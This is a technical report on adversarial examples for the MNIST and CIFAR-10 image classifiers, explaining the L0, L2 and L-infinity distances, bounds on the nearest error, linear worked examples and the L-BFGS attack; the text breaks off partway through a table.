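# Adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances: the L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA attacks

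## Image classifiers, the two datasets and the definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, gives it the wrong label. Often the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could add a hardly visible change to a correctly classified image and make the network give it a label of their choice. They had expected a good neural network to give nearby images the same label, since a picture of a car is still a picture of a car after a tiny change.

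Whether a change is slight depends on how it is measured. Work on images mostly uses one of three distances: L0 is the number of altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. Each distance has an early attack, a procedure for finding adversarial examples. L-BFGS (named after the optimisation algorithm it runs) uses L2, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses L-infinity, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses L0.

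*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to study these attacks. The first is security. Another is to compare machine vision with human vision, which the same perturbations rarely fool. A third is to test a system's worst-case behavior. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one.

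### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. LeCun, Cortes and Burges made it from black-and-white images that NIST, the US standards institute, had collected, half from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students (*THE MNIST DATABASE*). They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28×28. The scaling smoothed the edges of the strokes, which is the only reason the images contain grey. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers.

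Nearly all MNIST pixel values are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. A histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also has peaks at black and white. Rounding every pixel to black or white does little harm to a classifier's accuracy.

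CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Usually 50,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32×32 pixels with red, green and blue values, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers at the University of Toronto drew the images from a larger set called Tiny Images and gave them more reliable labels. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset dates from 2009 and was first intended for evaluating generative models. It later became a benchmark for classifiers.

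CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify than MNIST. A plain linear classifier gets 12% of the MNIST test digits wrong, and the best entry in LeCun and colleagues' table, a committee of 35 neural networks, gets 0.23% wrong. The baseline network that Krizhevsky lists for CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 18%, or 11% when it is also trained on modified copies of the images.

Both datasets store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers studying attacks usually divide them by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is then about 0.004, and turning a black pixel white changes its value by 1. Distances for the same change to an image look far larger on the 0–255 scale, so comparing two results requires checking the scale of each.

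### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes the list of pixel values x and returns one score per class, or ten for either dataset. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The raw scores from the last layer are the logits, Z(x), which can be any numbers, positive or negative.

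The softmax function then turns the logits into outputs F(x) that are positive and sum to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label C(x) is the class with the largest output, here the first. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so this is also the class with the largest logit. Training makes the outputs behave more like probabilities, and people read them that way, but on an adversarial example the wrong label can have an output close to 1.

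Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the output for the correct class y:

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\log F(x)_y$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 2.14 if the second is. The loss would be zero only if the output for the correct class were exactly 1.

This loss depends on both the network's weights θ and the pixels x, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The gradient with respect to the weights describes how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Training computes this gradient over many images and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the pixels, or input gradient, has one entry per pixel value, which makes 784 entries for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the entry for a pixel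 value is 2, increasing that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

An attack uses the input gradient. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, compare this with training, which minimises the loss over the weights θ for the given images, while the attacker holds θ fixed and maximises the loss over a perturbation δ added to the image. The PyTorch tutorial on FGSM explains that the attacker backpropagates gradients through the network as in training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* describes the same method for a network that is already trained.

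The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is F(x)_i − 1 if i is the correct class and F(x)_i otherwise. In the example with the first class correct, the derivatives are about −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. The attacker gets the input gradient by using the chain rule to carry these derivatives back through the earlier layers to the pixels. When the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, all the logit derivatives are close to zero, and the input gradient can be tiny even though the image has an adversarial example nearby.

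### The attacker's problem

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem as an optimisation: find the smallest perturbation, by L2 length, that makes the classifier output a chosen label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote it for any distance D:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

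Here x is the original image, t is the label the attacker wants, n is the number of pixel values, and x′ = x + δ is the altered image. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel between black and white. A real image file also needs whole numbers from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round their solutions to the nearest valid value. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, and when it does, they restore the attack by changing one pixel at a time. Most earlier work ignored the rounding, which rarely matters with a change of 0.1 per pixel.

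Authors differ on whether x must start out correctly classified. Carlini and colleagues note that some accept any nearby x′ whose label differs from that of x. This report uses the stricter definition, which requires x to be correctly classified so that the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes for the attack.

The formula above describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the network to give one particular wrong label, such as 8 for an image of a 3. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the condition becomes C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The untargeted problem is easier for the attacker, so resistance to untargeted attacks is a stronger property than resistance to targeted ones.

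A minimum-distance attack looks for the closest adversarial example. A fixed-budget attack looks for any adversarial example with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is a limit set in advance, usually by raising the loss as far as that limit allows. Robustness to a minimum-distance attack is summarized by the average or median distance over the test images. For a fixed-budget attack, the usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly when the attacker can change each image by a distance of up to ε.

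If we knew the exact distance from each correctly classified test image to its nearest adversarial example, we could calculate robust accuracy at any budget ε by counting the images whose distance exceeds ε. Conversely, repeating a fixed-budget attack with larger and smaller values of ε narrows down the minimum distance. A single robust accuracy figure is less informative than the distances because it doesn't show whether the remaining images would be misclassified at a slightly larger budget or only at one ten times as large.

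All three early attacks need gradients, and therefore access to the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and every weight. The formal definition in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* adds the training procedure, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Carlini and Wagner call white-box access a realistic assumption, because someone who can only query a network can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. Testing against white-box attackers is also stricter, because a network that withstands all of them also withstands attackers who know less, and the reverse does not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum for a credible test, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and may query the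 network.

A targeted attack leaves open which label to aim for, and the choice changes the measured distance. A 4 may need only a short extra stroke to pass for a 9 and far more to pass for a 0. Carlini and Wagner therefore report their results in three ways:

- **Average case:** pick the target at random from the wrong labels.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong label and keep the one that was easiest to reach.
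- **Worst case:** attack every wrong label and keep the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's side. The best case is nearly the same as an untargeted attack, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a faster and often less accurate way of trying every target and taking the closest result. Their networks have an accuracy of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. If an experiment includes images that the network already misclassifies, the best-case distance for those images is zero. At 80% accuracy, that would be one image in five, enough to lower the mean distance noticeably.

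### Bounds on the distance to the nearest error

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05 from an image, then 0.05 is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. The bound may be loose, since a better attack might succeed at 0.01. If the attack finds nothing, the image may still have an adversarial example nearby that the search missed. Proving a lower bound of r requires showing that no image within distance r gets a different label.

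Carlini, Katz and colleagues closed this gap on a small scale in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used Reluplex, a verifier that encodes a network and a distance limit as linear equations and ReLU constraints. It either proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit or returns one. They started from the distance that a strong attack had reached and ran a binary search on the limit until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other. They did this for all nine wrong labels on each of ten MNIST images, for a total of 90 searches.

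For a normally trained network under L-infinity, 38 of the 90 searches for the true minimum distance finished. In those 38 cases, the attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, close to the average true minimum of 0.038. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. The 38 were probably the easier cases, since the attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063 and the unfinished searches therefore had larger distances to cover on average. The network was also tiny, with 24 neurons in each layer and 97% accuracy, and in 2017 this kind of verification could handle only a few hundred neurons.

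Faster methods replace the exact network with a simpler approximation that still gives valid guarantees, though weaker ones. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the resulting lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example with the upper bounds from a strong iterative attack on ten MNIST images. The proven distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance the attack reached, both for normally trained networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples. The true minimum distance could be anywhere between the two. Carlini and colleagues also stress that proofs usually cover a specific set of images and guarantee nothing about other images.

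The amount of computation such calculations need helps to explain why MNIST and CIFAR-10 became the standard test datasets. Networks for them are small and quick to train, an attack can try all nine wrong labels for every image, and on MNIST a proof is sometimes feasible. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner had to sample 100 targets to estimate the best and worst cases. But results on small images may not hold for larger ones, and a finding on MNIST may not even hold for CIFAR-10. Of the detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the one that worked best on MNIST was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10. MNIST's pixels are also mostly close to black or white, so rounding the input first removes most of the perturbation. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, only the 6% of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the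 midpoint. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that an ordinary network with this rounding step made at most 11.4% errors under an iterated version of FGSM, and it reports no knowledge of a similarly simple trick for ImageNet. Even so, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) judged MNIST "far from being solved", because the strongest defence of the time held up under L-infinity but remained highly susceptible to L0 and L2 perturbations.

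## How L0, L2 and L-infinity measure a perturbation

A network can hold up under L-infinity and still fail under L0 or L2, because each distance permits a different set of changes to an image. All three depend only on the perturbation δ = x′ − x, a list of n numbers, with n = 784 for MNIST and n = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner present them as members of one family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

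With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, or L2 distance. As p grows, the largest entry makes up more and more of the sum, and in the limit only that entry matters, which gives the L-infinity distance:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. At p = 10 the Lp formula gives 0.402, close to the L-infinity distance of 0.4.

The formula is undefined at p = 0 because the outer exponent would be 1/0. If we drop that exponent and let p shrink towards 0, every non-zero |δᵢ|ᵖ approaches 1 and the zeros stay at 0, so the sum approaches the number of altered entries. This number is the L0 distance, which is 2 in the example. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that bounding it limits how many pixels change but not by how much.

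L0 is not a norm, though it is often called one. Doubling a perturbation has to double its norm, but (0.3, −0.4, 0) and its double, (0.6, −0.8, 0), both have an L0 distance of 2. L0 does behave like a distance in other ways. For instance, the sum of two perturbations can't alter more entries than the two alter separately in total.

L0 also has no useful gradient. Moving an entry of δ from 0.20 to 0.19 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops only when the entry reaches exactly zero. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps, so an attacker can't use gradient descent on the L0 distance to find which pixel to restore. The gradient of the L2 distance is δ/‖δ‖2, so a descent step shrinks every altered entry in proportion to its size. The gradient of the L-infinity distance is non-zero only at the entry with the largest magnitude.

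### The images within a budget

Under L2, the images within distance ε of x form a ball of radius ε. Under L-infinity, they form a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each entry can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

Under an L0 budget of k, the attacker can set any k entries of x to any valid values but must leave the rest fixed. Each choice of entries gives a k-dimensional slice through x, and the set of reachable inputs is the union of these slices. For an MNIST image, this set consists of 784 line segments that meet at x if the budget is one pixel, and 306,936 squares if it is two.

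The box constraint cuts all of these sets down. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, a mid-grey pixel can move between 0.2 and 0.8, but a black pixel can only move between 0 and 0.3. Without the box, the L0 slices would extend forever.

The L2 ball and the L-infinity cube are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two images in the set stays in the set, but the L0 set is not convex. For example, if one image differs from x only in its first pixel and another differs only in its second, their midpoint differs from x in both pixels and exceeds an L0 budget of one.

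In high dimensions, the cube's corners are much farther from x than the centres of its faces are. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the centre of each face is 0.1 away from x, but each corner is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away. The largest ball that fits inside the cube therefore has a radius of 0.1, and the smallest ball that contains it has a radius of 2.8. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared the volumes. The fraction of the enclosing ball that the cube fills shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, and a ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of about 0.48·ε√n, or 1.36 here. The L0 set has no volume unless the budget allows every entry to change.

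### Inequalities between the distances

The three distances constrain one another:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\|\delta\|_0}\cdot\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The derivation uses the squared L2 distance, which is the sum of the squared entries of δ. The largest of these squares is ‖δ‖∞² and none is negative, so the sum is at least ‖δ‖∞². Only ‖δ‖0 of them are non-zero, so the sum is at most ‖δ‖0·‖δ‖∞². Taking square roots gives both inequalities.

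The left inequality becomes an equality when only one entry changes, and the right one does when every altered entry changes by the same amount, up or down. Since at most n entries can change, the L2 distance never exceeds √n times the L-infinity distance.

On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits L2 distances of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Turning 20 black pixels white produces an L2 distance of √20 ≈ 4.5 and an L-infinity distance of 1. The inequality also gives a minimum number of altered entries. If a perturbation has an L2 distance of 2 and an L-infinity distance of 0.3, it alters at least 45 entries, because (2/0.3)² ≈ 44.4.

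A result under one distance therefore implies a result under another, but often a weak one. If no adversarial example exists within an L2 distance of 1 of an MNIST image, none exists within an L-infinity distance of 1/28 ≈ 0.036, because changing all 784 pixels by 1/28 gives an L2 distance of 1. Under L0, the same result rules out only adversarial examples that change a single pixel. Changing one pixel gives an L2 distance of at most 1, but turning two black pixels white gives 1.41.

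### Units

Papers often report the same distance in different units, most commonly because they use different pixel scales. An L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. L2 distances also shrink by a factor of 255, while L0 distances stay the same.

Some networks use neither scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a perturbation of 0.007 as the smallest step of an 8-bit image for one ImageNet network. On the 0–1 scale that step is 0.004, so the network's inputs must span a wider range. The paper's CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is not a tenth of the way from black to white, because it applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

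Papers also differ in whether they divide the L2 distance by √n. The undivided version is the Euclidean length, and the divided version is the RMS (root-mean-square) distortion, a kind of average change per entry. The factor √n is 28 on MNIST and about 55.4 on CIFAR-10, so an RMS distortion of 0.058 on MNIST equals an L2 distance of 1.62. A paper's wording doesn't always make clear which version it uses. Carlini and Wagner call their L2 distance "root-mean-square", but their formula doesn't divide by n.

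| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 |
| Entries (n) | 784 | 3,072 |
| √n | 28 | 55.4 |
| L2 distance at an RMS distortion of 0.058 | 1.62 | 3.21 |
| Largest L2 distance at an L-infinity distance of 8/255 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| Largest L2 distance at an L-infinity distance of 0.3 | 8.4 | 16.6 |

L2 distances can also be relative to the image. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) divide the length of each perturbation by the length of the image it alters. A digit made of 100 white pixels on black has length 10, so this makes the distance ten times smaller. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard get a similar effect by rescaling their MNIST images to length 1 before measuring.

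For colour images, L0 can count pixels or entries. Turning one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white alters one pixel but three entries, with an L2 distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, because they don't consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others. They drop this rule when comparing their attack with others that count differently. A perturbation that alters 30 entries could affect 10 to 30 pixels. The inequality above holds only when L0 counts entries.

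L0 distances can also be given as percentages of the input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) report in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that JSMA altered 4.02% of the input on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

### The perturbation that moves a linear score most

Consider a classifier that computes one score, s(x) = w·x + b, for an image x and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. The vector w is a list of n weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the original image is. To raise the score as far as possible within a given budget, an attacker chooses the allowed δ with the largest w·δ.

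**L-infinity.** Each entry contributes wᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ| when |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The attacker can reach this maximum for every entry at once by raising the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Under L-infinity, the size of a weight doesn't affect how far its pixel moves. A pixel with a weight of 0.01 moves as far as one with a weight of 5, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

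**L2.** The change in the score equals ‖w‖2·‖δ‖2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when δ points in the same direction as w:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

Under L2, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The limit applies to all the pixels together, so the attacker makes the largest changes where the weights are large.

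Under **L0**, the attacker can move k pixels as far as the box allows. A pixel with a positive weight can rise by 1 − xᵢ and add wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) to the score. A pixel with a negative weight can fall to 0 and add |wᵢ|xᵢ. The best perturbation takes the k pixels with the largest gains and moves each one all the way to white or black. Without the box, the attacker could raise the score without limit by changing any one pixel with a non-zero weight.

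The attacker reverses the signs to lower the score. The L-infinity and L2 formulas also assume that the perturbed pixels stay between 0 and 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the L-infinity result to show how small changes add up. If the weight vector w has n entries with an average magnitude of m, the score changes by εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.05 and n = 784, the change is 3.92. This reasoning led them to FGSM, which uses the gradient of a network's loss in place of w.

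The same formulas give the shortest distance to the boundary, where the score is zero. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε moves the score by up to ε‖w‖1, so the smallest one that reaches the boundary has size |s|/‖w‖1. For L2, the smallest size is |s|/‖w‖2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the perturbations of these sizes as −s·w/‖w‖2² for L2 and −s·sign(w)/‖w‖1 for L-infinity. They derive the general version from Hölder's inequality, which bounds w·δ by one norm of w times a matching norm of δ.

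With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each wrong label. For a wrong label k, the score becomes the correct class's logit minus the logit for k, and w becomes the difference between the two classes' weights. The attacker computes the distance to each boundary and takes the smallest. The nearest wrong label can depend on the distance used. Suppose the correct class's logit is 1 higher than the logits for labels A and B, and the weight differences are (3, 0, 0, 0) for A and (1, 1, 1, 1) for B. Label A is nearer under L2, at 0.33 against 0.50, but label B is nearer under L-infinity, at 0.25 against 0.33.

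### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier with weights w = (4, −2, 1, −1) and bias b = 0. The score is 0.5 × (4 − 2 + 1 − 1) = 1, and the label changes when the score falls below 0, so an attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.

Under L-infinity, the absolute weights add up to 8, so the smallest change is 1/8 = 0.125 on every pixel. The perturbation is (−0.125, 0.125, −0.125, 0.125). These changes lower the score by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, for a total of 1.

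Under L2, the squared weights add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22. The smallest perturbation is −w/22, or about (−0.182, 0.091, −0.045, 0.045), and its length is 1/√22 ≈ 0.213. The first pixel alone lowers the score by 16/22, almost three-quarters of the total.

Under L0, changing one pixel is enough. Lowering the first pixel by 0.25 changes the score by 4 × (−0.25) = −1. Changing only the second pixel would also work, but it would have to change by 0.5, to fully white. Both changes have the same L0 distance because each alters one pixel, so the table uses the smaller change. The third and fourth pixels can each lower the score by at most 0.5, so neither is enough alone.

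| Perturbation | L0 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest under L-infinity: 0.125 on every pixel | 4 | 0.250 | **0.125** |
| Smallest under L2: −w/22 | 4 | **0.213** | 0.182 |
| Smallest under L0: first pixel lowered by 0.25 | **1** | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The L-infinity answer changes every pixel a little, and the L0 answer changes a single pixel by twice as much, but both have the same L2 distance. The L0 answer's L-infinity distance is twice as large as necessary, while the L-infinity answer changes four times as many pixels as necessary. An attack designed for one distance can therefore look poor when measured by another.

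The box constraint can change all three answers. Suppose the first pixel starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and b rises to 1.6 so that the score is still 1. The first pixel can now fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4, so changes to the other pixels must lower it by the remaining 0.6. The smallest L-infinity distance rises from 0.125 to 0.15, and the smallest L2 distance from 0.213 to 0.265. Changing one pixel is still enough under L0, but it has to be the second pixel, and that pixel has to become completely white.

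### Random noise

If an attacker adds random noise instead of choosing a perturbation, the score barely changes. Noise with L2 length ε and a random direction changes the score by ε‖w‖2·cos θ, the same expression as before, except that the angle θ is now random.

If we rotate the coordinates so that w points along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of a random list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. All the axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. Random noise therefore moves the score about 1/28 as far as the best perturbation of the same length on MNIST, and about 1/55 as far on CIFAR-10. In the four-pixel example, the factor is 1/2.

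In high dimensions, random noise is very unlikely to align closely with the best perturbation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard prove that the cosine between the two reaches τ with a probability of at most 2·exp(−τ²n/2), where n is the number of input dimensions. On an MNIST-sized input, noise reaches a fifth of the best perturbation's effect less than once in three million draws, and the chance of reaching half the effect is below one in 10⁴².

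Their theorem also implies that, for a linear classifier with 784 inputs, random noise has to be between about 9 and 19 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label in 1% of draws. They illustrate how this ratio grows with image size using artificial images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line and are slightly brighter or darker overall, depending on the class. A linear classifier can tell the classes apart by total brightness. The average distance from the images to its boundary stays at 0.1 as the images get larger, but at 2,500 pixels the noise has to be at least 15 times that long.

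Under an L-infinity budget of ε, if each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the average change in the score is zero and the typical change is ε‖w‖2. The best choice of signs changes the score by ε‖w‖1. When all the weights have the same magnitude, this best change is again √n times the typical one. When one weight dominates, the two changes are nearly equal, and random signs work almost half the time. In the four-pixel example, exactly one of the 16 possible sign combinations reaches the boundary at a budget of 0.125.

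A neural network is not linear, so the √n gap might not apply to it. A boundary that curves towards the image would be easier to hit by chance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the gap persists if the boundary is flat enough. They also analysed an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, whose smallest successful perturbation should be √(n/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. Restricting the search to 1% of the dimensions should therefore make it 10 times as long.

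They checked this prediction on 1,000 images for each of several networks. At 1% of the dimensions, the perturbations averaged 1.05 times the predicted length for an MNIST network and 1.10 times for a CIFAR-10 network. These measurements do not cover fully random noise, because 1% is about 8 dimensions on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10, but they support the assumption that the boundaries are fairly flat. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested random noise directly on various datasets and models. Changing a label with random noise took many attempts and a much larger amplitude than the smallest adversarial perturbation of the same image.

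Training on noisy images is a weak defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on images with random noise added to each pixel. The noise was either +ε or −ε for the first network, and drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for the second. The first network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM's adversarial examples and the second 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Noise that averages zero usually has almost no effect on the score, so the noisy images are hardly more difficult to classify than the originals.

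### Reasons for preferring one distance

Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three distances and declined to say which is best, because none matches human perception perfectly. Other researchers have argued for a particular distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their case for L-infinity on the precision of pixels. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its label when every pixel changes by less than that. This justifies a tiny limit, but on MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 times larger. They justified that limit separately, on the grounds that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after changes of this size.

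Szegedy and colleagues had used L2 without deriving a threshold for a small perturbation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard infer from those results that an RMS distortion of up to about 0.1 counted as small, which is an L2 distance of 2.8 on MNIST. To set their own threshold, they measure the average L2 distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class, and assume that a perturbation one-tenth as long leaves the true class unchanged. For 4s and 5s rescaled to length 1, the average is 0.72, so the threshold is 0.072.

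They also dispute an argument that Goodfellow made for L-infinity in 2015. He pointed out that an L2 budget of 3.96 is large enough to turn a natural MNIST 3 into a 7. He then divided 3.96 by 28 to get an L-infinity budget of 0.1414, and found that attempts to change the digit failed within that budget. But the cube that this budget allows lies entirely inside the L2 ball and fills a tiny fraction of it, so it was bound to contain fewer images whose class had changed. A fairer test would give the cube and the ball equal volume, which raises the L-infinity budget to about 0.3. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard still think L-infinity is probably the better choice for MNIST, because a change of class requires some pixels to go from black to white.

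For images with less contrast, they give an example that favours L2, using drawings of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella in such similar shades that no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two of them. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball drawing therefore includes the other two drawings. An L2 ball of the same volume excludes them because they differ from the basketball drawing in many pixels.

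Papernot and colleagues wanted to alter as few inputs as possible, which favours L0. The related paper *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) says the right distance depends on the kind of input, and mentions images and malware. If a malware classifier receives a list of features that a program either has or lacks, changing a feature by 0.1 makes no sense, but an attacker can still count the features to add or remove.

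## L-BFGS: searching for the smallest L2 perturbation

L-BFGS, the earliest of the three attacks, looks for the shortest perturbation under L2 that gives an image x a target label t and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues call this perturbation r. Finding it exactly is hard in general. One difficulty is that a label doesn't change gradually. Most small changes to an image leave its label alone, so the label condition, C(x + r) = t, gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

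$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is now measured against the target label t, so with cross-entropy it is −log F(x+r)ₜ, which falls as the network's output for the target rises. A larger constant c penalizes distance more heavily. The attacker solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c, and each solution r may or may not give the image the target label.

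The paper prints |r| without specifying the norm or whether it is squared. Carlini and Wagner restate the attack with the squared L2 distance, which this report uses below. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) restates the attack with the L-infinity norm.

### Why a penalty can replace the label condition

If r is the best solution for some c, it is the shortest perturbation with a loss that low, because a shorter one with the same or lower loss would have a smaller total. With two classes, the label changes when the target's output passes one half, that is, when the loss falls below log 2 ≈ 0.69. The attacker only has to find the c whose solution has that loss.

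This works if the loss is a convex function of the pixels, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex objective is also a global minimum, so an optimiser that keeps lowering the objective ends at the best solution. Convexity also ensures that the solutions pass through every loss level as c changes. Szegedy and colleagues say that the penalty method would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

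A small example shows how a level can be skipped. Suppose an image has a loss of 1.3 and two adversarial examples. The nearer one has a squared distance of 1 and a loss of 0.65, and the farther one has a squared distance of 1.5 and a loss of 0.05. The nearer one has a lower objective than the unaltered image only if c + 0.65 < 1.3, so c must be below 0.65. It has a lower objective than the farther one only if c + 0.65 < 1.5c + 0.05, so c must be above 1.2. No c satisfies both conditions, so even a perfect optimiser would never return the nearer example.

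With ten classes, even a convex loss leaves a small error in the search for the smallest perturbation. The classifier picks the target class at an output of 0.3 if all the others are lower, but not at 0.45 if another class has 0.5, so the label doesn't change at any single loss level. Cross-entropy also decreases when the outputs of classes that were never close to being picked are lowered, so minimizing it can move the solution slightly away from the nearest image with the target label.

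Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that the untargeted problem is not convex even for a linear classifier. The images that a linear classifier gives one label form a convex region, but the images with other labels surround that region. An attacker can instead run one targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the smallest perturbation.

### Choosing c for the four-pixel image

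The four-pixel image from earlier has all its pixels at 0.5, weights w = (4, −2, 1, −1) and a score of 1. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is −w/22, with length 0.213. To find it with a penalty, take the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. An attacker who wants a negative score s minimises

$$c\,\|r\|_2^2 + \log(1 + e^{s}), \qquad s = 1 + w\cdot r$$

The solution points directly away from w unless a pixel hits the edge of the box, so r = −kw for some k > 0. The score is then s = 1 − 22k, and setting the derivative to zero gives 2ck = 1/(1 + e^−s). At the decision boundary, s = 0 and k = 1/22, so c/11 = 1/2 and c = 5.5.

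| c | L2 length of r | Score after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | −2.66 | label changes, with two pixels at their limits |
| 1 | 0.49 | −1.32 | label changes |
| 5 | 0.227 | −0.06 | label changes |
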